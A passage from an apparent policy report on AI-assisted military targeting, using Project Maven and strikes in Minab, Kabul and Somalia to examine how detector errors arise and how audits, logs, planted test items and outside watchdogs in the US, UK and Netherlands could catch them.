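The Pentagon began its full investigation in March. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a July CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. Officials told Bloomberg that the main report had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to withhold it until at least after the 3 November elections. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still under way.

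In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The investigators held that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, a duty that applies whether or not the planners used AI.

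Several officials with direct knowledge of the inquiry described the target passing through Maven, which is good evidence that it did. There is no evidence that a detector misread a picture of the school or that software decided to attack. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that AI was one part of a broader human process. Maven ranked a false record at the top of a list, and people took the ranking as a sign that someone or something had checked the record.

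In this strike, relevant information existed but never reached the people deciding. The analyst's note from 2019 was as invisible to a targeting officer in 2026 as a video clip below a filter's threshold, although no ranking had discarded it. The strike did not involve sorting drone video, so it doesn't measure the errors of a video filter.

### Kabul, 2021: an error without a filter

According to the Los Angeles Times, the Pentagon had built up its civilian-harm teams after a US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians because of a misidentification. The official review blamed confirmation bias in people watching drone video. Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. A crew expecting a car bomb, for instance, may mistake a man loading containers into a car for an attacker loading explosives.

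The Kabul finding supports Maven's defenders, who argue that people make fatal mistakes without a machine's help, so such mistakes in a strike that used Maven do not prove that Maven caused them. But the two kinds of bias can also reinforce each other. A crew might form its first belief from a machine's label, then interpret everything it sees in light of that belief. In Minab, an old database entry may have had this effect on anyone who looked at the images.

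After a strike like the one in Kabul, investigators can replay the video and ask what the crew should have noticed. If software filtered the footage, they also need the video the crew never received, along with the scores and threshold the software used to exclude it. Without these, investigators might blame the crew for missing something that never appeared on their screens.

### Somalia before and after Maven

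Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, at the Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed, according to Manson's reporting. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, a study for Airwars, compared reported civilian harm in the country before and after that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a news site's summary of the version in The Intercept, gives the main figures. The last two rows and the final column of this table contain some simple arithmetic:

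| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | × 2.4 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 | × 3.2 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | × 1.3 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | × 1.4 or more |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. If strikes had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. That accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 or so reflect deadlier strikes.

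The rise in the share of harmful strikes could be due to chance. In a standard statistical test that treats the fractions as 9 strikes out of 64 and 31 out of 153, a gap at least this large would appear more than one time in four even if the underlying rate had stayed the same.

Maven may still be partly responsible for the 35 deaths that came with more strikes, since finding more targets was one of the programme's aims. If Maven led commanders to strike more often, it contributed to those deaths even if every strike was as careful as before. The number of deaths per strike would not show this effect.

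#### Rules, tempo and a disconnected machine

The rules for strikes also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The Obama administration had already widened the grounds for air strikes in 2016, according to The War Horse, a news site about the military. The "before" period therefore covers at least two sets of rules, and the "after" period began under the loosest.

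Two well-documented incidents suggest that civilian deaths in these years can be explained without Maven. On 12 November 2017, weeks before the software arrived, a strike killed three civilian men, one of them a father of 13. Amnesty International, in a report described by The Intercept (2019), says the broader mandate created the conditions for incidents like this one.

On 1 April 2018 another strike killed 22-year-old Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam. They had caught a ride with some men to visit relatives (Pulitzer Center, 2023). A secret military investigation attributed the attack to faulty intelligence and rushed, imprecise targeting by a strike cell whose members considered themselves inexperienced, according to The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*. The investigator nevertheless found that the strike had complied with the rules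 of engagement. The strike took place after Maven's arrival, but the published findings do not mention the software, and it is not public whether the cell was using it.

It is also unclear how much US forces used Maven during the two years after its arrival. Kraus reported that special operators there disconnected the first algorithms. The study counts every strike after December 2017 in the "after" group, but a test of Maven's effects should put strikes carried out while the software was off in the "before" group.

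Bot Mutiny also reports Manson's finding that the earliest models were less than 30 per cent accurate in new terrain, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers had first trained the software on thousands of hours of footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known US conflicts. If the programme chose Somalia for trials because mistakes would attract less attention there, it could have done harm even with a fairly accurate detector. But Carroll's remark could equally refer to the looser rules, so it doesn't show whether those rules or the lack of attention mattered more.

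#### How firm the death counts are

Airwars compiles its Somalia records from official statements, news reports, social media, photographs and military documents obtained by journalists, according to The Intercept (2020). The US military's own count is too low to use instead. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, a running tally since 2007, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths, of which US forces have confirmed only five. Part of the gap may come from how the military classifies the dead. The Intercept (2019) reported that a military document and a former commander's remarks suggested US Africa Command might be counting every man of military age killed in a strike as a combatant.

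The study counts at least 104 deaths in two periods totalling four years, more than the tally's low estimate of 91 for almost nineteen years. The tally's main estimate covers only incidents that US forces have confirmed or for which Airwars considers the reporting fair. The study probably includes weaker reports too, which would make its count more sensitive to changes in how closely journalists and local people were following the strikes. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* adds that other countries' forces also operate in Somalia, so a count with broad criteria can attribute their strikes to the United States.

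The rise from 64 strikes to 153 is too large for a few wrong attributions to explain. But the smaller rise in deaths per strike, which is the part that might reflect less accurate targeting, rests on the least certain numbers.

#### What would separate the explanations

Shabibi does not claim that Maven caused the increase. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and the article in The Intercept describes establishing AI's role across a large enough sample as "nigh impossible". A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology was critical to protecting civilians, but the same secrecy leaves that claim without evidence too. If the Pentagon opened its strike records, the competing explanations would predict different things:

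| Main cause of the increase | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Looser rules | Harm rose after the rules changed but before Maven arrived, and later rose equally in strikes with and without it |
| Wrong or misleading flags | Strikes that began with a Maven detection harmed civilians more often than other strikes in the same months, under the same rules |
| More targets found by Maven | The number of proposed targets rose when units used Maven, with little change in harm per strike |
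| Fuller reporting | Reported deaths rose most in areas where journalists or monitors had gained better access |

Comparing strikes with and without Maven could be misleading if crews used the software mainly when a target was hard to identify, because those strikes would go wrong more often even if the software helped. It would be useful to compare strikes just before and after operators disconnected Maven or switched it back on, since the rules and the enemy probably changed little from one week to the next.

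Even complete records from Somalia might include too few strikes to settle the matter by statistics alone. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from one harmful strike in seven to one in five, researchers would need about 680 strikes in each group. Airwars lists only 302 declared US actions there since 2007. Investigators would have to combine records from several wars or reconstruct individual strikes, starting with what the software flagged and what the crew did before they fired.

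## Controls inside the agency

Investigators start after people have died, and they can reconstruct a strike only from the records the agency kept. An agency can also look for errors earlier, during its analysts' ordinary work. Nobody appears to have published a study that tested the available controls on military drone video, so most of the evidence comes from legal work, airport security and the experiments described earlier.

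### Testing by terrain and sensor

Maven's detectors did far worse in snow and jungle than in the desert, so a single accuracy figure is of little use to a unit about to move. Testers can instead list the conditions the unit expects, say four kinds of terrain, three sensors and two viewing angles, and measure precision and recall in each of the 24 combinations. The unit then relies on the detector only in the combinations where it passed. Since the system usually has the aircraft's position and the camera's angle, it could also warn analysts when a drone flies into untested conditions.

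Testers label every relevant object in the test footage, so this control can find misses and bias as well as false alarms. Labelling is also the main cost. With 100 labelled trucks in each combination, the grid needs 2,400, and a measured recall of 80 per cent in any one combination would still have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Testing in two seasons would double the number of trucks needed. The agency may not have even 100 usable pictures of a rare missile launcher. Federal News Network's *NGA to launch 700M data labeling competition* (2024) indicates how much labelling can cost.

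The Air Force's missile test is good evidence that changing the conditions can expose a serious weakness. But a grid of test conditions includes only those its designers thought of, and it goes out of date when the enemy changes vehicles.

### Accrediting models

In September 2024 the NGA, the US imagery agency, launched a pilot called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models, or AGAIM. Analysts draw GEOINT, or geospatial intelligence, from imagery and maps. According to MeriTalk's *NGA Launches New AI Accreditation Pilot*, the agency was then overseeing development of Maven's computer-vision models. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that Whitworth, then the agency's director, presented the pilot as a new government standard for judging how robust and reliable such models are.

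According to the NGA's announcement (2024), accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". An examiner who approves a team's procedures has reason to think the team would notice if its model failed in snow, provided the team tested it in snow. A unit in the Arctic would still need the test results to know how well the model works there.

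Approval of a team's procedures can remain valid when its software changes. Maven's team refined its software six times in just over a week during the first trial in 2017, so a certificate for one version would have been out of date within days. Examining procedures could also catch a fault that affects every model a team produces, such as tuning a detector on the same images used to test it.

According to Federal News Network, Whitworth said the aim was to ensure that anyone who touches the agency's code understands that "we're staying principled". The NGA also created a course in responsible AI for coders and users. It does not appear to have published which models passed, what a pass requires, or whether accredited models make fewer errors. The Pentagon's AI office took over the Maven platform in 2026, and it is unclear whether every model on it now needs the NGA's approval.

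### Showing calibrated confidence

After developers calibrate a detector's scores, they can show each score to analysts as a frequency, such as "60 of 100 boxes like this one were correct in similar terrain". That figure gives an analyst a reason to replay the clip, which a raw score of 0.90 might not.

Calibration also affects the wording of reports. Under the analytic standards for US intelligence agencies, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" means 80 to 95. In the earlier invented example, detections that scored 0.90 were right 60 per cent of the time. An analyst who relied on the raw score would write that the object was "very likely" a truck, when a probability of 60 per cent supports only "likely".

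This control requires a continuing supply of labelled footage from each area where the unit works. It mostly helps with false alarms and wrong labels. To help with misses, the screen would also need to show how many clips the filter has hidden and the latest estimate of its recall. The West Point cadets' response to claims of testing suggests that analysts might trust a wrong figure as readily as a right one.

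### Sampling the discarded set

Lawyers use an elusion test to check material that software has rejected. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the relevant documents from a collection too big for people to read, so software ranks the whole collection and reviewers read only the top of the list. For the test, reviewers then read a random sample of the rejected documents. The share of the sample that is relevant is the elusion rate.

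Suppose a collection of 100,000 documents contains 5,000 relevant ones. The software selects 8,000 documents, of which 4,000 are relevant, and rejects 92,000, of which 1,000 are relevant. Reviewers who read 1,500 rejected documents should find about 16 relevant ones:

elusion rate = 16 ÷ 1,500 = 1.07%

estimated misses = 1.07% × 92,000 = about 980

estimated recall = 4,000 ÷ (4,000 + 980) = 80%

The software missed a fifth of the relevant documents, even though its elusion rate was only about 1 per cent. An agency should therefore set its pass mark for recall rather than elusion. This is even more important for drone video, where relevant clips are rarer. The earlier filter missed ten relevant clips among the 98,911 it discarded, which is an elusion rate of 0.01 per cent. A filter that flagged nothing would have a rate of only 0.1 per cent.

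The test works well for the lawsuit because the rejected documents contain many misses. A random sample of 1,500 discarded drone clips would most likely contain no misses. Lawyers also have an opponent who wants to see the missing documents and can challenge a poor test in court. Inside an agency, the people who run the test may also have chosen the threshold.

#### Looking near the threshold

Reviewers can find more misses for the same effort by concentrating on clips that the AI almost selected for display. Suppose six of the ten misses are among the 2,000 clips just below the threshold, and the other four are among the remaining 96,911. Reviewers have time to open 1,000 clips, which takes about 11 hours at 40 seconds each.

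| How reviewers choose the 1,000 clips | Chance of finding a miss near the threshold | Chance of finding a low-scoring miss |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole discarded set | 6% | 4% |
| 800 from near the threshold, 200 from the rest | 95% | 0.8% |
| All from near the threshold | 98% | 0% |

Concentrating the search on borderline clips makes it almost certain to succeed, when it would otherwise probably fail. It also gives developers examples for retraining the detector and helps a unit judge whether a slightly lower threshold would be worth the extra viewing.

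The weakness is that reviewers use the detector's own score to choose which clips to check. Suppose they open half of the 2,000 borderline clips and find three misses. They would estimate six misses in that group. If they assumed that the rest of the discarded set contained no misses, they would put recall at 90 ÷ 96, or 94 per cent, when the true figure is 90 per cent. Suppose an armed group then starts using a kind of motorcycle that the detector has never learned to recognise, and 40 more relevant clips receive scores close to zero. True recall falls to 90 ÷ 140, or 64 per cent, but the borderline audit still gives 94 per cent.

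To find targets that the detector missed and scored low, reviewers need to choose clips without relying on that detector. After a roadside bombing, they could pull all the discarded footage of that road. They could also follow up patrol reports, or run a detector that another company trained on different images. Reviewers can prove this way that the filter misses motorcycles, but they can't estimate how often, because nobody knows what chance each clip had of being chosen. Estimating the rate still requires a small random sample, spread across districts so that reviewers have some chance of noticing a failure limited to one of them.

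Auditing even 1,000 clips would nearly double the viewing time, since the flagged clips take about 12 hours to watch. An agency could audit one batch in ten, and the first batch after every move or software update.

### Planted test items

Airports test their screeners during ordinary shifts. Software inserts a picture of a gun or knife into the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener presses a button when they see it. The machine then reveals that the item was fake and records the result. Managers learn how often each screener notices such items without waiting for a real weapon.

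In drone surveillance, a planted clip of a known truck tests only the analyst if the agency inserts it after the filter, but tests the filter as well if it is added to the raw video. Suppose an agency adds 50 such clips to the raw video, the filter passes 40, and analysts recognise the truck in 32 of those. The filter and the analysts each find 80 per cent of the trucks that reach them, but together they find 64 per cent. With just 50 clips, the true detection rate could plausibly be between about half and three-quarters.

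Planted items take less work than a random audit, because the agency already knows where the targets are. But they have to be realistic. The detector will find clips from its own training data too easily, and a computer-generated truck may have odd edges that make it easier or harder to detect than a real one. A friendly unit could drive real vehicles under the aircraft's flight path, which would also test the camera and the data link but would cost much more.

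A report of a planted target could reach a drone's crew, a danger that airports don't face to the same degree. Agencies should therefore plant targets in recorded footage and remove them before any report leaves the unit.

Planted clips, like the inserted cases in breast screening, are useful for measuring recall rather than raising it, and only for the kinds of target that somebody thought to plant.

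### A second analyst who doesn't see the score

A second analyst can watch a clip without seeing the detector's box, label or score, or the first analyst's decision. If the two disagree, a supervisor examines the clip. This can catch a wrong label that the first analyst accepted too readily.

Even if the score is hidden, a second analyst who receives only flagged clips can guess that the machine found something in them. The agency can remove this cue by mixing in discarded clips. For the batch of 1,089 flagged clips, the second analyst might review one in ten, mixed with an equal number from just below the threshold. That comes to 218 clips, or about two and a half hours of viewing. The review also serves as a small audit of the discarded clips.

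A second analyst probably needs to be kept separate, since Skitka's pairs of students, who saw the same aid, did no better than students alone. Nobody appears to have tested proper separation on drone video. Separation also cannot remove a bias both analysts share. If both have learned to treat men of a certain age as probable fighters, they will agree, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

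### Logs of what was shown and hidden

Most systems keep some record of what analysts report. A useful log also covers what they never saw. In the earlier priority queue, the pickup stopping at a house ranked third and the analyst had time for two clips. A log of that clip could contain these entries:

| Record | Entry for the pickup clip | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and score | Version 14, score 3.20 | Whether a newer version would rank it differently |
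| Place in the queue | Third of four | Which clips came first |
| Display | Listed on the screen at 14:05 | Whether the analyst could have chosen it |
| Viewing | Nobody opened it | That no person judged the footage |
| Overruling | None | Whether anyone changed the machine's result |
| Storage | Footage kept for two years | Whether a reviewer can still watch it |

At 500 bytes a clip, the entries for 100,000 clips need only 50 megabytes. At 6 megabits a second, the 700,000 hours of video that Central Command collected in 2017 would fill about 1.9 million gigabytes. Storing that much video is expensive, but a large data centre can hold it.

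The model version is important because software changes. Fischer and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was unclear whether the machine-learning functions in commercial intelligence software would give the same results after an update. If an agency logs only the score, an investigator who reruns the clip a year later may get a different score and be unable to tell why.

The other controls depend on a log. Reviewers, for example, can't sample a discarded set that nobody recorded. A full log could also have shown whether software helped to select the target where Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi died. But a log can't correct an error when it happens, and there is no direct evidence that logging makes analysts more careful.

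The log also creates risks. It shows how long each analyst watched each clip, and managers could use that to demand faster work. Keeping the footage means keeping pictures of people who have nothing to do with the war. Fischer and colleagues argue that a design that solves one ethical problem often creates another, and use privacy and accountability as their example. An agency could reduce this conflict by letting only auditors open old footage and by deleting it on a set date, but an investigation that began after that date would have no footage to examine.

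### Limits on review speed

An agency can set a minimum time for each decision or a maximum number of decisions an hour. Either limit would prevent approvals like the 20-second ones Israeli officers described. The effect depends on which decisions the agency slows down.

If the agency applies the minimum viewing time to every clip, analysts may miss more. An analyst who spends 40 seconds on each clip can watch 1,080 in a twelve-hour shift, almost all of the 1,089 that the filter flagged. With a minimum of 80 seconds, the same analyst would watch 540 and leave the lower-ranked half unopened. The agency would need a second analyst to watch as many clips as before.

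A limit on strike decisions takes much less staff time. At five minutes each, even the 1,000 targets struck on the first day of the Iran war would take about 83 hours, or seven people each working a twelve-hour shift. Commanders may object that a moving target could get away in that time, so the rule would need an exception for urgent cases, with a record of who used it.

A limit gives reviewers time for a proper check, although the experiments on rare targets showed that more time does not guarantee closer attention. The log can show whether a reviewer used the time to replay the video or look at older footage.

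### The right to pause a model

When a detector starts failing, someone must be able to switch it off without waiting for the next contract review. Special operators in Somalia did this informally when they disconnected Maven's first algorithms.

A detector that misses things is less likely to provoke that reaction, so a rule for pausing the filter should include measurements of misses. For example, a supervisor might have to suspend the filter if it finds fewer than 70 per cent of the planted clips, or if an audit shows that it misses a whole class of vehicle.

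Pausing the model also has a drawback, because footage keeps arriving. If an analyst can watch only 1,089 clips in a shift, switching off the filter leaves nearly 99,000 unwatched, without anyone having chosen which ones. The unit can often take a less drastic step, such as returning to the previous version, lowering the threshold for one district, or keeping the boxes on live video but no longer using them to hide anything. There is no published evidence on how often units pause their models or whether commanders let them.

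### Which control catches which error

| Control | False alarms | Misses | Bias | Lost records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests by terrain and sensor | Yes | Yes, in the tested conditions | Yes, if testers compare places and groups | No |
| Accreditation | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | No |
| Calibrated confidence | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Sampling the discarded set | No | Yes | Yes, if spread across districts | No |
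| Planted items | No | Yes, for known targets | Partly | No |
| Separate second analyst | Yes | Only with discarded clips | Only if the analysts don't share it | No |
| Logs | Help to trace them | Show what the system hid | Can reveal patterns | Yes |
| Speed limits | Some | May increase them | No | No |
| Pausing a model | Stops repeats | Stops repeats | Stops repeats | No |

### What US intelligence rules require

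The main US rules for AI in intelligence are in ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025). ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. The director signed the directive on 17 January 2025, three days before the Biden administration ended. It requires some of the controls quite clearly and leaves out others:

| Control | What the directive requires |
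|---|---|
| Testing | Agencies must approve each AI system for its particular use and keep testing for unexpected changes in performance |
| Confidence | AI must, where relevant, allow staff to follow the analytic standards |
| Sampling the discarded set | Agencies must audit performance periodically, by a method they choose |
| Planted items, second analysts, speed limits | Nothing specific |
| Logs | Agencies must track where each model comes from, register it, and keep data traceable as far as practicable |
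| Pausing | Staff must be able to reject AI findings, and each agency's AI chief oversees a model's removal from use |

An agency could satisfy the audit rule by checking only the clips its analysts had opened, which would reveal false alarms but no misses. The right to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" the software's findings has the same gap, because a clip below the threshold never becomes a finding.

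The directive also requires agencies to tell people who receive intelligence when AI "produced or substantially influenced" it, unless security prevents this. Read broadly, this requirement covers an analyst's own report on footage that a filter selected, but an agency could easily read it more narrowly and label only text that a machine had written. Agencies may waive the minimum practices for managing risk, and normally have three days to report the waiver to the intelligence community's AI chief.

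These rules cover the intelligence agencies. A combat headquarters that uses Maven to choose targets generally works under the Pentagon's rules instead.

### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded the Biden administration's national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, "and associated guidance". NSM-25's companion framework listed restricted uses and minimum safeguards. ODNI's directive relies on both NSM-25 and the framework for its impact assessments and risk management rules, so those parts now refer to standards that the president has withdrawn. The directive's requirements for audits, a model register and staff who can reject AI findings do not depend on either document.

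The directive was still on ODNI's public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, in April 2026, and there is no public sign that the office has withdrawn it since. But in July, ODNI's web page of AI ethics documents, *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community*, still listed the framework that the president had rescinded a month earlier. An agency lawyer could therefore reasonably dispute which safeguards were still compulsory.

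The agencies would still be subject to some AI rules if the directive were withdrawn. A federal law, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* (2026), requires the Director of National Intelligence to maintain policies on documentation, audits and other subjects. A president can replace those policies but cannot repeal the law that requires them.

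NSPM-11 ordered replacements: a new policy on AI in national security systems and an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, both due by 3 September, and standard methods for testing AI, due by 3 October. It is not publicly clear whether the agencies met these deadlines. Some of the results may be secret, because the memorandum provides for a classified annex and requires publication of the test methods only "where appropriate". The weapons directive may matter little here, since software that sorts video for analysts is not itself a weapon.

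The memorandum contains some safeguards, including required testing and a statement that commanders remain accountable. It also defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it, which could support a right to pause a model. Another clause says that no company may be able to disable a system that US forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier that discovered a dangerous fault would therefore have to persuade the agency to switch the model off.

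Commentators disagree about whether the memorandum made AI governance more or less cautious. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, describes a decisive move from cautious governance to rapid adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, says the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes a more careful administration. Klare compares the memorandum with Trump's hands-off approach of early 2025, while *Speed Over Caution* compares it with the Biden rules it replaced. The second comparison is more relevant to a video filter because the memorandum withdrew specific safeguards before their replacements were ready.

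#### The Pentagon and the border

A 2021 Pentagon memo sets out six tenets for responsible AI, which encourage verification and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on how ten AI projects were following the memo. Some of these projects identify targets or process surveillance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR report, most had taken at least initial steps. But officials on four projects said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

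The review covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some at an early stage, so the results don't show how well the Pentagon monitors Maven. The findings on staffing apply more widely. The division that helps to teach the guidelines had permission to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are in a memo and do not have the force of a department instruction. The Pentagon agreed to clarify responsibilities and address the shortage, but had done neither by 22 October. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had argued in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

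Different rules apply at the southern border, where Customs and Border Protection has used Maven. Its parent department, Homeland Security, has revised its AI directive to let its AI chief waive any requirement, including a ban on a particular use, if law and government-wide policy allow it. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the directive now requires human oversight only for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. The earlier version required oversight for any AI that affected safety or rights. A detection that leads officers to stop someone might well qualify as high-impact, but a failure to detect someone lost in the desert probably would not, because no decision follows from it.

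### The UK's JSP 936

Britain's equivalent is JSP 936, set out in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The ministry has since called it the principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly, and there is no public sign that it has been withdrawn or replaced. AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a summary awaiting peer review, lists the policy's principles as human centricity, responsibility, understanding, reliability, and the mitigation of bias and harm. The policy also covers safety, security and assurance throughout a system's life.

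JSP 936 relies heavily on named officials and trained staff. Each major organisation in the ministry has appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The directive also requires people who work with AI to have suitable qualifications and experience, as the Centre for Military Ethics' *Principles into Practice* explains. A senior officer responsible for a filter could order an audit of the footage it discards, and a unit would know whom to ask for permission to pause it. The appointments show that the ministry has organised oversight, but it would need to publish test results to show that they reduce errors.

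The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) state that "Responsible AI is not free" and call for the ministry to budget for training, skills and technical assurance. Part 2 of JSP 936 contains the detailed tool for assessing ethical risks. The Centre for Military Ethics' *Supporting Resources* describes that part as unavailable to the general public, so outsiders cannot check whether project teams are asked to examine what a filter discards.

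## Oversight from outside the agency

The public cannot read Part 2 of JSP 936, but Britain and several other democracies have watchdogs cleared to read secret documents. A watchdog that sees only an agency's rules and finished reports can check whether staff followed procedure, but it needs to see much more to find out what a filter hides.

### What an overseer would need

To judge a ranking system, an inspector needs the model and its threshold, the agency's test results, the logs and the discarded footage. The inspector also needs colleagues who can work with this material, and the legal power to demand it if the agency refuses. Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security*, concluded that overseers must have technical expertise and enough information to judge each use of AI. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study,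 so critics are not alone in calling for this.

Even inspectors with full access have limited time. Suppose four of them spend five eight-hour days at an agency, or 160 hours. The random audit of 25,600 discarded clips described earlier would take 284 hours. Inspectors could more quickly rewatch 200 clips that the agency's own auditors have cleared, which would take just over two hours and give some idea of how careful those auditors were. They could also bring 50 truck clips that the agency has never seen and have staff run them through the filter. If only 30 got through, the filter's recall for such trucks would probably be between 46 and 72 per cent, and a claim of 90 per cent would be hard to defend. Neither test requires inspectors to understand how the model works.

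### Britain's commissioner and technical panel

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) oversees how about 600 British public authorities use covert powers such as interception. Its judicial commissioners approve the most intrusive warrants, and its inspectors later check how authorities used their powers. According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), the office carried out 393 inspections that year. Its budget for 2025/26 was £15.31 million, about 4 per cent less than the year before, and the office warned that further cuts could make inspections rarer or less thorough.

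In 2024 the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) defined which uses of AI fall within its remit. They include tools that analyse data obtained through covert powers, and tools that help decide what to keep, share or delete. Inspectors now use these criteria, but the AI chapter of IPCO's report gives no findings about any particular tool. IPCO's main concern is that using AI may invade more people's privacy, or invade it more deeply. A filter could satisfy an inspector on privacy and still miss half the trucks it is meant to find. IPCO also oversees only the use of particular legal powers, so footage that a British drone records over a foreign battlefield probably falls mostly outside its remit.

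IPCO's technical knowledge comes partly from its Technology Advisory Panel, which Computer Weekly describes as a group of six experts. Panel members joined inspections at MI5, GCHQ and other bodies in 2024. The panel's *AI Assessment Framework* sets out questions for four stages of a model's life (concept, development, operation and use of the results) to establish whether the model is the right tool for a task. The framework is neither a legal test nor IPCO policy. The panel's chair, the computer scientist Muffy Calder, also co-wrote an earlier framework for judging how far automated analysis intrudes on privacy (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023). Her current term runs for two years from January 2026 (IPCO, 2026).

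IPCO states that the panel's advice cannot constrain the judicial commissioners. Much of that advice is too sensitive to publish, according to IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel* page, so outsiders cannot tell whether the panel has ever examined what a filter missed.

IPCO has used its power to compel disclosure to obtain withheld documents at least once. During an inspection of the Foreign Office in November 2023, it learned of assessments that officials had cited in applications for certain overseas activities. The foreign secretary refused to release them in July 2024, the first such refusal by any public authority. A new foreign secretary provided them in September, after IPCO made a formal request under its legal powers. IPCO knew what to ask for because the applications mentioned the documents. Inspectors have no similar way to learn of a discarded clip unless the agency has logged it.

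The report also describes a case closer to the problem of unseen errors. In 2023 IPCO asked MI5 and GCHQ to check how they tracked removable media such as USB sticks. Both agencies were missing a considerable number of devices that might have held classified material, though most were encrypted or needed a PIN. IPCO blamed the losses on earlier weaknesses in the agencies' audit systems. The losses were discovered because an outside body asked for a check, and a request to sample discarded footage could reveal errors in the same way.

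An agency may report more errors because it has become better at finding them. MI5 reported 113 errors involving bulk personal datasets in 2024, up from 43 the year before. IPCO attributed the rise to stronger auditing by MI5, and most of the errors came from typing mistakes. An agency that began sampling its discarded footage would likewise report more misses than one that never checked, so an overseer who compared agencies by their reported errors would penalise the more careful one.

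### The Dutch review committee

The Dutch committee CTIVD, which oversees the country's civilian intelligence service (AIVD) and its military counterpart (MIVD), has examined the software and data these services use. Its *Voortgangsrapportage III*, a progress report on the 2017 intelligence law, included spot checks of automated data analysis and of data reduction, which means discarding material the services do not need. A later report, *Automated OSINT*, covered commercial and other tools that search public sources, and treated the tools separately from the datasets they draw on. This distinction is also useful for drone video, because a service may record footage lawfully but sort it with a poor detector.

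In December 2025 the committee announced an investigation into the bulk interception of communications. One part examined how the services apply filters, and officials were preparing the government's response in August 2026, according to AIVD's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie op CTIVD-rapport nr. 85 over de toepassing van het filterkader* (2026). The investigation may be the closest any outside body has come to reviewing anything like a drone video filter. But a privacy watchdog mainly checks whether an interception filter keeps too much about people of no interest, while an overseer of drone video must also check whether the filter discards too much.

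The committee could probably ask that second question. CTIVD's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2024*, describes a mission that goes beyond legal compliance and includes preventing unwanted effects on society and drawing attention to risks. An updated protocol of May 2026 describes forms of oversight other than full reports, which might suit software that changes every few weeks.

Another CTIVD report dealt with bulk datasets, large collections in which most of the people are not targets and never will be. In July 2026 the responsible ministers accepted most of its recommendations, at least in part. AIVD and MIVD (2026) reported that they were building an application to end a user's access to data automatically when permission expires, and promised to extend the internal logging of their systems. An outside review can thus persuade an agency to commit to better records. But these records would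 mainly show who had access to data, and someone investigating a missed truck would also need to know what the software filtered out.

### American overseers

The Pentagon's inspector general can access the department's records and subpoena documents from contractors. In January 2022 the office published an evaluation of how officials monitored and managed Maven's contracts. A contract review can show whether a supplier delivered what it promised, but a detector can meet its contract and still miss many vehicles. The defense secretary can stop an audit on national security grounds, although Congress must then receive notice. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general, which may make their successors more cautious about a programme the administration favours.

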